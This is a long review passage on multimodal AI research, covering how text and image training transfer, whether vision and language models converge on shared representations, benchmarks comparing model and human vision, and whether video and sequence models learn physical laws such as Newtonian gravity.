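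Language data helps vision more consistently than visual data helps language. Han and colleagues started with 50 billion visual tokens and added up to 200 billion text tokens. Image generation improved, and scores rose on every group of picture questions, especially those that need general knowledge or ask about charts and printed words. They conclude that language data generally improves performance on visual tasks. The models with more text also had more training overall, but Tong and colleagues controlled for this. They found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of picture questions and 80 billion tokens of other data beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of picture questions.

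Liew's tiny exchange rate for captions is compatible with these results. Knowing what a thermometer is for helps answer questions about a photograph of one, but it doesn't help much in predicting the photograph's caption.

Han and colleagues also tested individual concepts using computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. They removed a concept, such as yellow, from the picture-generation examples but kept it in the descriptions and questions. The model learned to recognise yellow things but could not draw them. The same happened with shapes. Size, number and spatial relations transferred partly from recognition to drawing. For example, a model that had learned to recognise "four objects" was somewhat better at drawing four.

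In the opposite direction, being able to draw a colour or shape did not let a model answer questions about it straight away. But when the researchers restored the missing examples, it learned to answer them faster than a model with no previous training on the concept. People who can recognise yellow can usually pick out the yellow paint, so this separation between recognising and producing is one way these models differ from people.

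### Whether all senses lead to the same representation

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow, those trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. If this is true, a large enough language model would represent the world in the same way as a model trained on images, and the choice between text and images would matter only for convenience. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to predict that, if brains share this representation, whatever moves models toward it should also make them resemble recordings of brain activity more closely.

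The main evidence was a test with 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia:

1. A vision model turns each picture into an embedding, and a language model does the same with each caption.
2. For each picture, the program finds the ten others whose embeddings are closest.
3. It does the same for the caption.
4. The score is the share of the ten neighbours that appear in both lists, averaged over all pairs.

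In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and got a score of 0.135. This means that, on average, 1.35 of the ten neighbours were the same, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues had also found that better language models scored higher.

With only 1,024 pictures, however, two models can agree because the collection contains no closer matches. If it has only three cars, both models will pick the other two as neighbours of the third. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million pictures instead, the score fell to 0.008, or one shared neighbour for about every twelve pictures. With more choice, the vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions that name the same make of car. The larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop,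 because scores between two vision models held steady as the collection grew. The rise in scores with better language models also levelled off among recent ones.

Richer captions did not close the gap, although a defender of the hypothesis could argue that the language model had no chance to agree because the original captions never mentioned the angle. The score at 15 million is still far above chance, and agreement stayed stable when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood in step with the collection. Vision and language models therefore share a rough map of the world, in which cars lie near other cars and far from fish, but they differ in the finer arrangement within each category.

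Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also found the original case too strong. Some measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. When they corrected for this, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, but agreement among close neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues think the remaining agreement is the same rough agreement about categories, since Gröger and colleagues also used small collections.

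How well models agree also depends on the image. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree with one another about each image, and shows that choosing images by this measure changes how well vision and language models align. An average alignment score over a test set can therefore reflect the choice of images as well as the models.

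*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that correlations alone cannot settle what a representation is about. For example, a unit that responds to both cats and small dogs might represent cats and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent small furry animals. The paper suggests looking at what a model uses a representation for in a task.

The loss of agreement on detail matters most for the wider dispute. A model can learn from text that cars and fish are different kinds of thing, but there is reason to train it on images if it needs to judge the angle of a car from its appearance.

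### Movement, depth and touch

Tong and colleagues tested whether general training on text and images also helps a model predict the results of movement. They gave it four frames from a camera on a moving robot and a movement described in text, and trained it to generate the next view. A program then used the model to plan routes toward the view in a goal photograph, much as V-JEPA 2 was used to plan a robot arm's movements.

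A model trained on 50 billion tokens of this navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video planned more accurate routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In a second test, with 200 billion tokens in total, accuracy barely improved after navigation data reached 1% of the total. So the model appears to have learned most of what it needed from general data. It used the same Transformer throughout.

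One per cent is still 2 billion tokens, enough for about 1.5 million examples of five frames each. The models also relied on an image network already trained on captioned pictures, so their visual training did not start entirely from scratch. The test mainly covers how a scene looks from a new position, so a model could do well on it without being able to predict what happens when a cup hits the floor.

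Engineers have connected many other sensors to similar networks. DeepMind's Gato (2022) turned a robot's joint readings and movements into tokens, and a single Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters played video games, captioned pictures and stacked blocks with a real arm. Meta's ImageBind (2023) mapped images, text, sound, depth, heat and motion-sensor readings into one embedding space, using images to link the others. A touch dataset published in 2024 has about 44,000 pairs of camera images and touch readings, while one of Shukor and colleagues' sources of captioned images has 2 billion examples. Depth and shape may also be harder to connect with language, since Koepke and colleagues cite work where networks trained only on three-dimensional data aligned more weakly with text.

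These systems show that a Transformer can accept such inputs. The scaling studies described here cover text, images, video and audio. None of them measured how much touch or depth data helps with anything else, so there is no estimate of how much text a given amount of touch data could replace.

### How far these experiments are from the largest models

Wu and colleagues' largest model has 3 billion active parameters and took about 6 × 10^21 operations to train on 325 billion tokens. A training run of 10^26 operations uses some 17,000 times as many. Tong and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to runs of up to about 10^21 operations, so their 51-fold figure for a trillion parameters is a very long extrapolation.

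Several trends in these experiments would favour mixing modalities in larger models. Competition between modalities for parameters should matter less when a model has more parameters. As models got larger, images helped spatial reasoning more in Wu's experiments, and the advantage of adding captions late shrank in Liew's.

Direct tests of such extrapolations go only a short way beyond the fitted models. Khandelwal and colleagues checked their law on a model with 12.6 billion parameters, about 1.5 times the size of the largest model used to fit it, and on two runs that added images and audio to an existing language model. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones. The exception was for a model switched from text alone to mostly images and audio, whose text loss rose sharply and did not settle. Leading developers increasingly train on several modalities from the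 start and must already know how these trends continue at much larger scale, but they keep their data mixtures secret.

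## Whether models see as people do

Anyone can test a model's vision by showing it a picture and asking about it, even without knowing what went into its training. Researchers have mostly used tasks that people find trivial, to learn whether models lack something people take for granted. The results changed a great deal during 2026, and some famous failures have almost disappeared.

### Circles, lines and clocks

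In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues asked four leading models whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed and which letter of a word was circled. The models averaged less than 60%, and the best got about three quarters right. *BLINK* (2024) contains 3,807 multiple-choice questions on classic vision problems, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People answered 95.7% correctly and GPT-4V answered 51% correctly, compared with 38% for guessing. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested in both papers.

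Analogue clocks became the best-known example. *Lost in Time* (2025) gave seven models simple clock faces set to the full hour. All seven misread two, four and five o'clock, while only one misread twelve. In September 2025, Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a harder test with 180 faces, 11 models and five people. According to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026), people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, with a median error of three minutes. The best model read 13.3% correctly, with a median error of an hour. A random guess would typically be off by three hours, measured the shorter way around the dial, so the model got a little information from the hands.

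Changing the models' reasoning budgets made little difference to how well they read clocks, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. On a later leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. If a model misjudges the angle of a hand, careful reasoning from that angle still leads to the wrong time.

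Even so, the record has risen quickly. The best model scored 50.1% in Stanford HAI's 2026 report, and by mid-September GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people. Part of the rise comes from changes to the test, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 13.3% at launch to 18.9% on the later leaderboard. Even measured from 18.9%, the record more than tripled in a year. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol, so 66.7% may already be out of date.

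A shortage of suitable training pictures probably explains much of the early failure to read clocks. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, suspected that training sets contained too few clocks showing different times. They found that GPT-4.1 had made progress but generalised poorly to unfamiliar clocks. Illingworth points out that a clock face has a right answer and that anyone can generate unlimited labelled examples, so the gap is easy to close once a benchmark draws attention to it. Most of ClockBench is private, so models can't simply have memorised its answers, but developers could have trained them on similar clocks.

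More training examples don't always make models see as well as people. *VisRes Bench* (2025) tests, among other things, whether models can complete pictures with missing parts, a task on which people score about 91%. Fine-tuning models on 100,000 images made for each type of task raised their accuracy but left it far below the human level. The gains were smaller on pictures that were blurred, unusually bright or dark, or reduced to edges.

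### Puzzles for small children

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, built a test around abilities that people develop before or alongside language. They took ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, and ended up with 388 questions of 22 types that need very little reading or general knowledge. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 14.2%. The gap varied a good deal from task to task:

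| Task | Adults | Best model, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Count stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find the identical figure | 80% | 26.5% |
| Solve a maze | 95% | 30% |
| Choose the view of an object from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 70% |
| Follow lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% |

To compare models with children, Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These age comparisons are rough, because the test was short and all the children came from one school.

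The researchers think the models fail because they turn pictures into words too early. A person tracing a tangled line keeps following that line, whereas a model describes the route ("left, then down") and may switch to another line at a crossing. Letting models draw the answer did not solve this. On a version of the test that asks for drawings, the best of three image generators scored 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes.

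Making the model bigger helped only a little. Within the Qwen3-VL family, reasoning models with 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 14.6%, 13.1%, 17.4% and 22.2%. The largest model has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 7.6 points higher, a gain of about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a model would need about 17 more tenfold increases in parameters to match adults.

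That extrapolation was out of date within about six months. *Kimi K3*, the model card for an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports scores from July 2026 of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. The accuracy gap to adults had shrunk from 44 percentage points to fewer than 4. But these models could write and run Python programs while they worked, which the models in January could not. A program can pick out all the pixels of one colour and check which end of the picture they connect to, or run a search algorithm on a maze, so these scores don't measure how well the networks themselves see.

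The model card has no BabyVision scores without Python, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed. It has scores with and without Python for ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, each of which a model gets five attempts to answer. Claude Fable 5 scored 23% without Python and 46% with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 17% to 35%. On Moonshot's own test of elementary perception, the highest score in the card was 59.7%.

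### What a glance reveals

People also see things that a picture only implies, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why a man has stopped running after a bus. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 288 images and 234 video clips. Models answer in their own words, and a judge model accepts an answer only if it meets every criterion on a list. Two other judge models, from different companies, agreed with the main one on more than 95% of answers.

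Twenty people scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models in the paper, scored 53.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, but both top scores have margins of error of about four points, so Argon and Astra are effectively tied. Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so the models do use them.

This gap is still wide, but newer versions of the same models have closed part of it. The scores below are for models without tools:

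| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 24.5% | Muse Spark 1.3 | 37.4% |

Almost all of OpenAI's gain came between GPT-6 Sol, which scored 31.2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol. Longer reasoning can't explain that jump, because GPT-6.1 Sol used about 30% fewer reasoning tokens. The jump could have come from a larger model, different data or more reinforcement learning, and the scores don't show which.

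Video was harder than still images for 23 of the 25 models, by 7.3 points on average. In April, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) had already listed learning from video among AI's weak points. Some of this weakness comes from models receiving only part of each clip. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when the researchers gave it up to 500 frames of each clip instead of 10. The models did worst on social questions, averaging 24.4% on those and 34.1% on the rest.

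### Looking again and thinking longer

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them the model misread something visible, and in 41% it failed to infer something the picture only implied. Faulty logic accounted for 5%. This helps explain why extra reasoning brought uneven gains. On questions about what had happened before a picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra scored 48% at medium effort, 64% at high effort and 56% at maximum effort. On questions about whether something was within reach, it scored 22% at both medium and maximum effort.

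Tools that let a model crop, enlarge and resample a picture helped more. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it worked inside Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex, reached 59.3%. The number of errors of each kind, added up over four combinations of model and software, shows where a second look helps:

| Error | Without tools | With tools |
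|---|---|---|
| Missed a decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misjudged which way something faced | 117 | 93 |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 |

People answer from the same flat picture as the models, so it must contain the clues people need to judge depth, such as perspective and the familiar sizes of things. The models have not learned to use these clues as reliably as people do, and enlarging the picture doesn't add depth to it.

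A second look also takes time. Inside Claude Code, the models wrote more than 42,000 reasoning tokens per question. At 100 tokens a second, that takes more than seven minutes, while a person sees the answer at a glance. Looking more often doesn't always help, either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test with scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to its 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%.

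Models have caught up faster on practical tasks that ordinary people would find harder. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs each. Gemini 4 Carbon ties the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random plans get 0 and perfect ones get 1. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finds the mistake in a photograph of badly assembled furniture about 80% of the time, up from 28% for the best model ten months earlier, though it is still too slow to guide someone in real time. On a test of reading specialised professional charts in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 45%.

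The latest models can match people at reconstructing an apartment from photographs but still do much worse than people at judging what is within reach. A person's score on one of these tasks gives some indication of their score on the other, but we can't assume this is true of a model.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

To find out whether a model recognises things in the same way as people do, researchers use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. The shape bias is the share of answers that follow the outline:

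shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues showed people and ResNet-50, a standard image network, pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time. Texture is an unreliable guide in new conditions. In fog or in a line drawing, for example, most of a cat's fur can't be seen, but its outline is still visible.

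Scale has narrowed this gap. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for one version of a Transformer trained on about 4 billion images. This was the highest measured in a network at the time, when most were between 20% and 30%. Changing the training images can also narrow the gap. The small ResNet-50 had relied on texture because texture worked on its original training data. The 2019 study raised its shape bias to 81% by training it on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated what was in them.

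Language models that take images fall between people and image-only networks in how much they rely on shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased*, found that these models often relied on shape more than their own image networks did. They moved the shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the question. The models also differ from people in this respect, since people would give the same answer however the question was phrased.

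A model with a strong shape bias can still make different mistakes from people, so researchers also measure error consistency, which is how much more often people and models fail on the same images than chance would produce. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of networks with 90 people, who gave 85,120 responses to distorted and unusual pictures. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 test sets, but they failed on different pictures from people, and mostly on the same pictures as one another. Networks trained on 10 to 1,000 times as much data often made errors more like people's.

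People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, to stop them from studying it. This limit favoured the networks, because people would have done better with more time. The study also predates today's large multimodal models, so it can't show how human-like those models' errors are.

Guo and colleagues provide newer evidence that models resemble one another. On questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. That figure overstates the resemblance, because the question largely determines the likely cause of failure. For example, a model that gets a parking question wrong has usually misjudged a size. Still, one model may miss another's mistakes if the two are often wrong together, so it is worth checking how often that happens before using one to check the other.

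### Behaviour and the brain

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, measured how scale affects the resemblance between neural networks and primate vision. They evaluated more than 600 networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data under controlled conditions. They compared the networks' behaviour on object recognition with people's, and the networks' internal activity with recordings from the areas of the primate brain that recognise objects.

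Gokce and Schrimpf found that as models and datasets grew, the models' agreement with human behaviour kept rising, while their agreement with brain recordings rose at first and then levelled off. Both patterns held across the architectures and datasets they tried, though some designs needed less compute to reach the same agreement. They conclude that scale alone might be enough to reproduce how people recognise objects, but that with current architectures and data it won't produce better models of the brain's visual system.

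Behaviour kept improving with scale, which is good news for someone who only needs a machine to behave like a person. It is less reassuring about unfamiliar situations, because two systems that work differently inside can agree on every picture tested so far and disagree on a new kind of picture. The plateau might come partly from the measurement, since the recordings cover a limited number of neurons and pictures.

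Scale helped less in tests of similarity judgement, where people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Someone shown a dog, a wolf and a sofa picks the sofa, and choices across many such triplets show how people organise what they see. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well its choices matched people's. The training data and objective mattered much more.

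Two years later Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to teach the human arrangement directly:

1. They fitted a "teacher" network to a large collection of people's odd-one-out choices.
2. The teacher then judged a much larger set of pictures that no person had rated.
3. They fine-tuned existing vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

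The retrained models matched people's judgements, and their uncertainty, more closely on several similarity tasks. They also got better at machine-learning tasks such as learning a new category from very few examples and coping with pictures unlike those in training. Organising pictures as people do therefore seems to be useful in itself. Teaching the models to do so took far less change than a new architecture would, but it required human judgements that ordinary web data don't contain.

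### Learning from a child's view

A child sees only a small number of homes, people and toys, yet learns to recognise things almost anywhere. Researchers test how much a network can learn from such limited material by training it on video from cameras that small children wear on their heads. The best-known collection, SAYCam, has 472 hours of infants' recordings, according to a student poster by David Li (2025) at Boston University.

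Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from one boy, made between the ages of 6 and 25 months and covering about 1% of his waking time. The recordings contained 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults talking to him. The network learned to give a frame and the words spoken at that moment similar embeddings, and to give mismatched frames and words different ones.

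The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames from the boy's recordings. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, got 66.7%. The child's network came close with about a ten-thousandth as many picture-text pairs, but it had the advantage of being tested on rooms and toys that were in its training data. On clean pictures of unfamiliar objects, its accuracy fell to 34.7%.

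The network learned some links between words and things without any built-in knowledge of objects or grammar. But people had transcribed the speech for it, so it received separate written words instead of the stream of sound that infants hear. It was also tested by choosing among four pictures, which is much easier than naming a thing or asking for it.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Orhan and Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, with no language. On average, the networks performed about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet's curated photographs. They learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects without any labels. Networks trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture got an object's approximate outline, colour and texture right but struggled with finer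 detail.

Long and colleagues have since made a larger and sharper set of recordings, BabyView. The 2025 version has 868 hours from children between six months and three years old. Networks trained on more of these recordings performed better, but still worse than networks trained on curated pictures, especially in vision. In *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on infants' recordings and tested it on ten tasks adapted from a standard assessment of young children. It beat GPT-4o on some of them, which shows that a small model can do well on tasks close to its training data.

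### How many years of video

Emin Orhan has published two very different answers to whether more hours of the same kind of video would be enough, and the answer depends on how one extrapolates from existing results. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021), he trained networks on increasing amounts of natural video and extrapolated to human-level recognition on ImageNet. He estimated that reaching it would typically take between a million and a billion years of video.

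Such figures are very sensitive to the slope. In an invented example, a network gets 40% right after 1,000 hours of video and gains 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase. To reach 90%, it needs ten more tenfold increases, or 10^13 hours, which is over a billion years. If the slope were doubled to 10 points, it would need 10^8 hours, or about 11,000 years, which is 100,000 times less video.

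Orhan's second study changed the slope by enlarging the network and sharpening the pictures along with the data. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) estimates that far less video would do:

| | Largest run | Estimate for human-level recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 633 million | 2.5 billion |
| Video | 5,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Picture size | 476 × 476 pixels | 952 × 952 pixels |

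Twenty thousand hours is 2.3 years of continuous video, or about five years of waking life by the count LeCun uses in his argument about a four-year-old's eyes. If the estimate is right, a plain Transformer could learn to recognise objects from roughly as much visual experience as a young child has had.

The extrapolation is more credible than one of a million years because it goes only to four times the parameters, hours and pixels of the largest run. But it covers only object recognition in photographs, and the network still needs labelled examples to connect what it has learned to category names. Much of the video also came from cameras worn by adults, who go to more places than toddlers do. A network that met this target could still be poor at judging depth or reach, where frontier models make many of their remaining errors.

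Children have another advantage with those skills because they choose where to look, pick things up and turn them around, and find out at once whether an object was as close as it seemed. A network trained on the recording receives the images that resulted from these choices but can't make its own. More recorded video doesn't change that, though letting a robot explore might.

### People fail visual tests too

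Benchmarks like these give a one-sided picture because their designers choose questions that people find easy. Guo and colleagues started with 3,466 questions and kept 522, dropping any that reviewers could not agree on. People's score of 93.1% is therefore largely a result of this selection. A benchmark made of questions that models answer easily would make people look bad.

People also do badly on some visual puzzles, and failing an unusual puzzle doesn't prove that a model can't see, just as it doesn't for a person. In *SPHINX* (2025), people scored 48.4% on finding the odd one out among repeating border patterns with different symmetries. Those who had more experience with such puzzles did much better, and on some tasks GPT-5 came close to or exceeded the human score. Even on BabyVision, adults with university degrees failed to find the identical figure one time in five.

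For many uses, a machine doesn't need to see as people do. A system that reads medical scans is more useful as a second opinion if its mistakes differ from the doctor's. A machine that copied human vision would also copy its weaknesses: it would be fooled by illusions and often overlook what it didn't expect.

This objection is stronger for errors and experience than for accuracy on everyday scenes. A household robot sent to fetch a glass has to determine correctly whether the glass is within reach, whatever method it uses. People find the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* easy because they deal with such situations all day, and machines that share their homes and roads will have to deal with them too. The best models of late 2026 still get more than 40% of these questions wrong, even with tools for cropping and zooming.

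## Whether models can predict the physical world

A model may recognize that a glass stands at the edge of a table but be unable to predict how it will fall. Video models train directly on this kind of prediction because they have to generate the next frames. They can do it by learning how things move or by imitating the most similar videos in their training data. Both methods give nearly the same result on familiar scenes, so researchers look for scenes where the results would differ.

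### Balls in a simulated world

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest experiment of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They simulated coloured balls obeying the laws of mechanics and rendered the results as 32-frame videos. One set of videos shows a ball moving at constant speed, another shows two balls colliding and bouncing apart, and the third shows a ball moving sideways while it falls. The team trained diffusion Transformers from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos, so the models had no other source of knowledge about motion. Each model then received the first three frames of a new video, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program measured how far the balls' speed in the generated frames was from the correct value.

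For constant motion, moving from the smallest model and dataset to the largest cut this error from 0.022 to 0.012. The method gives an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos, so the largest model was almost perfect. But this was for balls whose sizes and speeds were within the training range. Outside that range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Scale didn't consistently help there. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

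Kang and colleagues call video models' generalisation "case-based" because the models copy the nearest training example instead of applying a rule. A model trained only on fast balls made slow ones speed up. When the training videos also included mirror images, some slow balls reversed direction in the middle of the video. Models trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. Colour mattered most in determining which example was nearest, followed by size, speed and shape.

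Scale helped much more with new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulated world, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, making 70 possible combinations. The team kept ten combinations for testing and had people mark the generated videos that broke the laws of physics.

| Model size | Combinations in training | Implausible videos on new combinations |
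|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 10% |
| 90 million parameters | 60 | 24% |

This result matters more in practice than the failure with unusually fast balls, because everyday scenes are mostly new arrangements of familiar things. Leaving gaps in the middle of the training range also did less harm than leaving out the extremes. When the researchers left out some pairs of collision speeds but trained on the surrounding pairs, the error stayed low.

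Supporters of scaling can therefore reply that web video already covers most of the speeds and sizes people meet, but real scenes vary in many ways at once. If a scene has ten independent features and the training data cover 90% of the range of each, only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of scenes fall inside the range on all ten.

The experiment also gives little evidence of how people would do, because Kang and colleagues assume that people extrapolate easily but tested no one. A person would also have years of experience, whereas the model had seen only coloured balls. Testing large video generators instead is difficult. *PhysWeep* (2026) tried to check for case-based copying in models pretrained on ordinary video, but the open model LTX-Video produced only one usable clip in 110 attempts at a pendulum outside the chosen range.

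### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict very well inside its training range without learning the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They rounded each coordinate of a planet's position to one of 7,000 values and gave each value its own token, so predicting an orbit became next-token prediction. On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

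Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the finished model a little further to output this force. Then they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas for the model's answers, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

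Part of this test was unfair to the Transformer. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it can barely be inferred from the positions. But the model also predicted forces badly in our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed and the model had been given examples of the correct forces.

The same team found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. The models had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict the next token.

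Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the missing force law to details of the set-up. With 7,000 values per coordinate, neighbouring positions are about 2 million kilometres apart, and their tokens start out as unrelated as "cat" and "Tuesday". The model has to learn from data which ones are close together, and it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances it can't compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues made three changes:

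1. They gave the Transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens.
2. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors.
3. They limited how many past positions it could use.

The third change decided what the model learned. Liu and colleagues tested how accurately a simple linear formula could recover the force, or the shape of the orbit, from the network's internal activity (1 is perfect):

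| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two successive positions give a planet's location and speed, which are enough to calculate its path with Newton's law. Given 100 positions, the model fitted an ellipse to them and predicted the next positions along it, much as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

The model that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for the argument that better prediction leads to a better model of the world, because the model with the lower error represented the force less well.

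But an ellipse predicts the orbit well as long as one planet circles one sun, so relying on it caused the model no errors in training. If a second star passed through some of the simulated systems, ellipses would fail and forces would become useful for prediction. Neither team trained a model on such systems. Liu and colleagues also didn't show that their model can use the force it contains in a new task, which is what Vafa tested.

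### What the newest video models can do

Large video generators are far more flexible than these small models. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction and had it generate an eight-second video. Veo 3 could outline objects, solve small mazes and do many other visual tasks that Google had not specifically trained it to do. It did better than Veo 2, released only months earlier. However, a language model rewrites the instructions before they reach the video model. The researchers treat the two as one system and acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks.

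Newer video generators can also pick up a task from examples, as GPT-3 did with text. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 without any further training. For one task, they invented a rule for scrambling colours, which the models were unlikely to have seen before. Given only a description of the rule in words, Omni did about as badly as if it had left the picture unchanged. One worked example lowered its error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts for still images.

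They also had the models show a ball rolling down obstacles into one of three containers. Giving the models up to two or three examples reduced the errors, but more examples made performance worse. The researchers think the models blend the scenes and movements of different examples, which resembles the copying that Kang found. Both models remain worse than specialised ones at standard vision tasks. Most of the researchers on these two papers work at Google DeepMind, but they also found that ByteDance's model learns from examples.

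Interactive world simulators go further by letting the user move around in the video while the model generates it. Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026 and opened it to subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It generates sound as well as pictures, and its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor's, according to *Google's Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (gen-ai.news, 2026). Google also advertises more realistic physics, but that claim needs testing. The company acknowledges that objects and details can drift over time (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). Two minutes is long enough to try out an idea for a game, but too short for a household robot, which has to remember where it left a glass an hour ago.

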